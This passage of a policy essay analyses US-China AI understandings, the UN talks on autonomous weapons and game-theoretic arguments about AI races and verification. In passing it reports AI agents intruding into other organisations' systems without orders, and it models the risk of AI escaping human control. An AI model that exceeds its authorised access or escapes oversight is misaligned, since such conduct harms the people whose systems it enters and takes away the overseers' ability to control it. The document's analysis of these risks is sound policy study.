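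Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he described the agreement more broadly, as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes. The broader rule would apply to a single drone strike, but a rule on major operations might not.

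The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi may well have agreed to it, but if the governments argue about a breach, China can say it never promised anything so specific.

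| | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | a written statement from each side | a written statement from each side | an interview with the US treasury secretary |
| American account | humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | a dialogue and an incident channel | no major military operation without a human involved |
| Chinese account | much the same | much the same | AI should stay under human control |
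| Left undefined | "human control" | "incident" | "major" and "involved" |
| Checks on compliance | none announced | not applicable, since it forbids nothing | none announced |

TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

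The incident channel may do more good than its modest wording suggests. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders, as OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems in 2026. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion isn't a deliberate attack. In 1940 a navigation error over London helped end the restraint on bombing cities. A quick, believable explanation might stop an AI accident from having a similar effect.

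The two countries were still planning the channel in November, when Bessent said they were "establishing" it, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It could also fail in a crisis. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

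### The talks on autonomous weapons

Many more states have taken part in the talks on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that this definition excludes a drone whose human operator chooses each target, and includes some weapons that don't use AI. The general laws of war already apply to these weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically.

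Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. In *UN* (2025), Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using this rule to stop negotiations on a binding treaty.

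The UN General Assembly decides by majority, although its resolutions do not bind states. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution that arranged further talks in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. In October 2026, 163 countries in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Red Cross statement quoted by Anews. This was a stronger demand than the 2024 resolution made, and almost as many countries backed it.

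The treaty's members then met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly review conference. A group of government experts had already settled elements of a possible agreement, but not whether it should be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners wanted a protocol within a year that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

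Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November, the conference gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that the secretary-general had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

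The result was a small step forward because the experts now have to produce a text. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) records that the previous review conference asked them only to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures", and gave them ten days of meetings the following year. But the treaty's members still have to adopt the text by consensus, so the governments that refused a binding mandate in 2026 can block a binding protocol in 2028.

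China's position differs from those of the United States and Russia. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted China among 40 countries that wanted new law on autonomous weapons. But China wanted to ban only their use, which would leave it free to develop and stockpile them.

Supporters of a ban could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating a treaty among willing states, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. They could then adopt a strict text without Russian or American consent. Those two countries would probably stay outside, however, and a ban can lose members that fear an armed neighbour that never joined, as the landmine treaty has. A government that expects to face Russian autonomous drones would have the same reason to leave, or never to join.

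Such a treaty could still be useful because it would settle which weapons the ban covers. The major powers might accept that definition if their interests changed, much as later diplomats built on the 1899 ban on gas shells. This is a reason to write the rule early, but in the meantime the treaty would do little to restrain the countries that develop the most advanced weapons.

### The Global Call's deadline

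The Global Call's deadline was the end of 2026. By late November governments had only partial agreements, none of them an enforceable prohibition that bound the leading AI powers. The Shenzhen understanding had no published text, the Geneva experts had until 2028, the Paris declaration had no means of enforcement, and the EU's bans applied only in its own market.

The campaign had allowed about fifteen months. Governments needed decades to make the ban on the slave trade effective and years to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, so missing this deadline is weak evidence about whether AI red lines can work. The political obstacles are more discouraging. In Geneva, most governments wanted to go faster, but two of the most powerful refused.

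### American and Chinese positions on slowing down

Trump has rejected limits on the pace of AI development. After the September summit he told reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed that the US leads China by at least a year, perhaps two, according to an AP report in Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*. He has also opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he concedes that it has "some bad elements" and needs watching. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that he has dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax".

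At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries have a responsibility to keep AI under human control and make it serve people's well-being. This sounds more favourable to red lines, but it isn't an offer to stop at any particular capability. The country that is behind also has an interest in persuading the one ahead to be careful. Still, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

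The United States restricts only China's AI development. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China objected. Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and the understanding on military decisions, which he said had "nothing to do with competition".

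Bessent's remark suggests that the two governments could reach that understanding because it did not restrict their AI race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A government that believes it is winning can risk talks, but has less reason to accept a limit that would stop it from extending its lead.

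American policy could change, since some American politicians disagree with Trump. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. One legislator's demand is far from becoming law, but committed abolitionists were also a small minority in the British Parliament.

### The argument from decisive advantage

Some people expect every important AI red line to fail because crossing it could bring more power than any earlier technology. The argument has five premises:

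1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain an advantage so large that it could dominate its rivals.
2. The lead would last long enough for the state to use it.
3. Crossing the red line is what would produce this advantage.
4. The state would remain in control of what it had built.
5. Rival governments believe all this, or believe that the others do.

If the premises are true, each government will cross the line when it can, because punishment comes too late to matter, as in the repeated game when victory is certain. The argument has some historical support. Lena Trabucco concludes in a Hoover Institution essay that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

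The most serious fear is that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. A superintelligent system might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. A state with such a system could then threaten a nuclear power without fearing a nuclear reply. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks the other side could respond with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can settle this by experiment. Even if Fearon is right, a government that wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail may still act on that belief.

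A one- or two-year lead, which is what Trump estimates, would matter little for most weapons because they take longer than that to design and build. It could matter a great deal if AI greatly accelerates research. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade". At that average rate, a one-year lead would be worth ten years of ordinary progress. Sceptics reply that new weapons would still have to be procured and produced, so a state might have the design for a missile defence long before it had the missiles.

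Espionage could also shorten the lead. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive (*The Closing Window*, 2026). If a superintelligent system's weights were about as small, a rival might catch up by stealing one file. The rival would still need enough chips to run many copies, and the leader might guard this file better than any other secret.

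A rival could also use force before the leader had won. States that feared a decisive shift in power have started preventive wars, and data centres are large, fixed targets. This could give a rival a response window, but a dangerous one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would readily attack a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and they compare this with the risks that the United States accepted in the Cuban missile crisis. The threat of attack would therefore be most believable when the need to attack was most urgent, and too weak to deter earlier steps in AI development.

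The premise that crossing a red line gives a state a decisive advantage is false for many red lines. A country does not gain world dominance by letting a machine launch its nuclear missiles, or by using AI for social scoring or to impersonate humans. A state that already has nuclear weapons would gain little from AI that helps people design others. The premise fits limits on capability much better, above all the proposed ban on systems that improve themselves without human approval, because faster self-improvement might produce a decisive lead.

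Barnett thinks the temptation could be strongest for models that automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious than that of a system that can do direct harm. A government could tell itself it was only buying better research tools. The argument is therefore a serious problem for a few red lines but not for most.

**Whether the winner stays in control.** Rendall and colleagues list three risks of a race. A state could be overtaken, it could set off a war, or everyone could lose control of AI. If control is lost, the state that finished first gets no prize. This changes the payoffs in the two-player game. Suppose that crossing the line alone brings T with probability 1 − d, but that with probability d the system escapes control and everyone gets L. A player then does at least as well by keeping a line that its rival keeps if

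R ≥ (1 − d)T + dL, or d ≥ (T − R)/(T − L)

If a state gets T = 5 from crossing a red line while its rival observes it, and R = 3 when both observe it, a loss of control that leaves everyone with L = 0 has to be at least 40% likely before crossing stops being the better choice. If the loss is much worse, say L = −15, a 10% chance is enough. The game is then an assurance game, in which neither state gains by crossing the line as long as the other observes it.

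A player that expects its rival to cross the red line faces most of the danger even if it holds back. With L = −15 and a 10% danger from the rival alone, holding back is worth −1.5. Joining the race is worth 1 − 16d′, where d′ is the danger when both race, so joining is the better choice unless d′ is above about 16%. Shared danger gives both governments a reason to want an agreement without making them trust each other.

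The value of d that matters is the one leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar's review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A president who calls the danger a hoax puts d near zero, so the race looks like a prisoner's dilemma to him, whatever the experts think.

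Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to prevent it. But their disbelief also makes a limit on AI capability harder to agree on, because they see neither the danger that would justify the limit nor the need to stop a rival in the same position.

The decisive-advantage argument therefore holds for some red lines, depending on what leaders believe. A voluntary limit on superintelligence looks fragile while leaders see superintelligence mainly as a prize. The argument would be much weaker if they came to think that superintelligence would probably destroy the state that owned it.

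### Cheap limits and expensive ones

The argument applies much better to some kinds of limit than to others, so it makes sense to judge each kind separately against the seven conditions drawn from older bans. The judgements below are inferences from the evidence in this section and from what inspectors can currently observe.

| Condition | Human control of nuclear launch | Human control of autonomous weapons | Limits on capability |
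|---|---|---|---|
| Low gain | yes for the strongest powers | no | no |
| Clear line | partly | not yet | yes, if it limits training |
| Detection | no | partly | partly |
| Punishment | none agreed | none agreed | possible, at the risk of war |
| Common rule | partly | no | no |
| Stigma | probably strong | growing | weak |
| Institution | no | only talks | no |

Human control of nuclear launch is the red line most likely to last, although inspectors could hardly verify it. The United States and China have nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air, so an enemy would struggle to destroy them all before a human could respond. Letting a machine decide to launch would save a few minutes and expose the country using it to a catastrophic malfunction. States therefore give up little by keeping this limit, as with the ban on blinding lasers.

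Weaker nuclear powers may see this differently. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and Rendall and colleagues note that automation might appeal to states that are losing ground to their rivals. A government that feared losing its leaders and missiles in the same attack could see automation as useful. China's incentives might shift too. In 2024 the Pentagon expected China to keep many of its weapons at higher readiness by 2030, and forces on high alert have less time for human decisions.

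Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because letting the machine choose the target is often what makes the weapon useful. The submarine rule failed because of a similar conflict between obeying the law and fighting effectively. Public evidence often doesn't show how much a human was involved in a particular strike, so an army that broke a limit on autonomous weapons could plausibly deny it.

Governments could also argue about where a ban applies. Trabucco gives the example of expanding bullets, which the Hague conference of 1899 banned because of the terrible wounds they cause. Many colonial powers claimed the ban covered only wars among European nations.

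A narrow ban would have a better chance than a general one. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. An army could comply and still use autonomous systems against missiles, tanks and aircraft, so it would give up less than under a general ban. Commanders also already have reasons to distrust unpredictable weapons. But armies want drones that target soldiers, and activists say that drones able to strike targets independently are already in use in some conflicts.

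Limits on AI capability meet the fewest of the conditions that help a red line last. They would require rivals to give up what they are competing for, and no one could force a great power to comply as Britain forced Brazil. The best substitute for a low gain from breaking the limits would be a shared belief that the gain is illusory because nobody could control the system. Barnett argues that lasting restraint of almost any kind needs international verification.

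A breach would also be unusually hard to reverse. Inspectors could count the destroyed shells after chemical disarmament, but Barnett points out that a state that had trained a dangerous model could probably never prove it had deleted every copy. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so once it exists, the parties would have to monitor far more machines to keep the same limit.

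Barnett classes governments' refusal to accept verification, their lack of means to enforce a limit, and the political influence of AI companies as reversible obstacles. He considers better algorithms and the existence of dangerous models almost impossible to reverse. A government that changes its mind after an accident could drop its objection to inspectors within weeks, but by then a limit might no longer be enforceable. Keeping track of chips now would preserve the option of a later limit without requiring Washington or Beijing to slow down, so it is a much smaller concession than a red line on capability.
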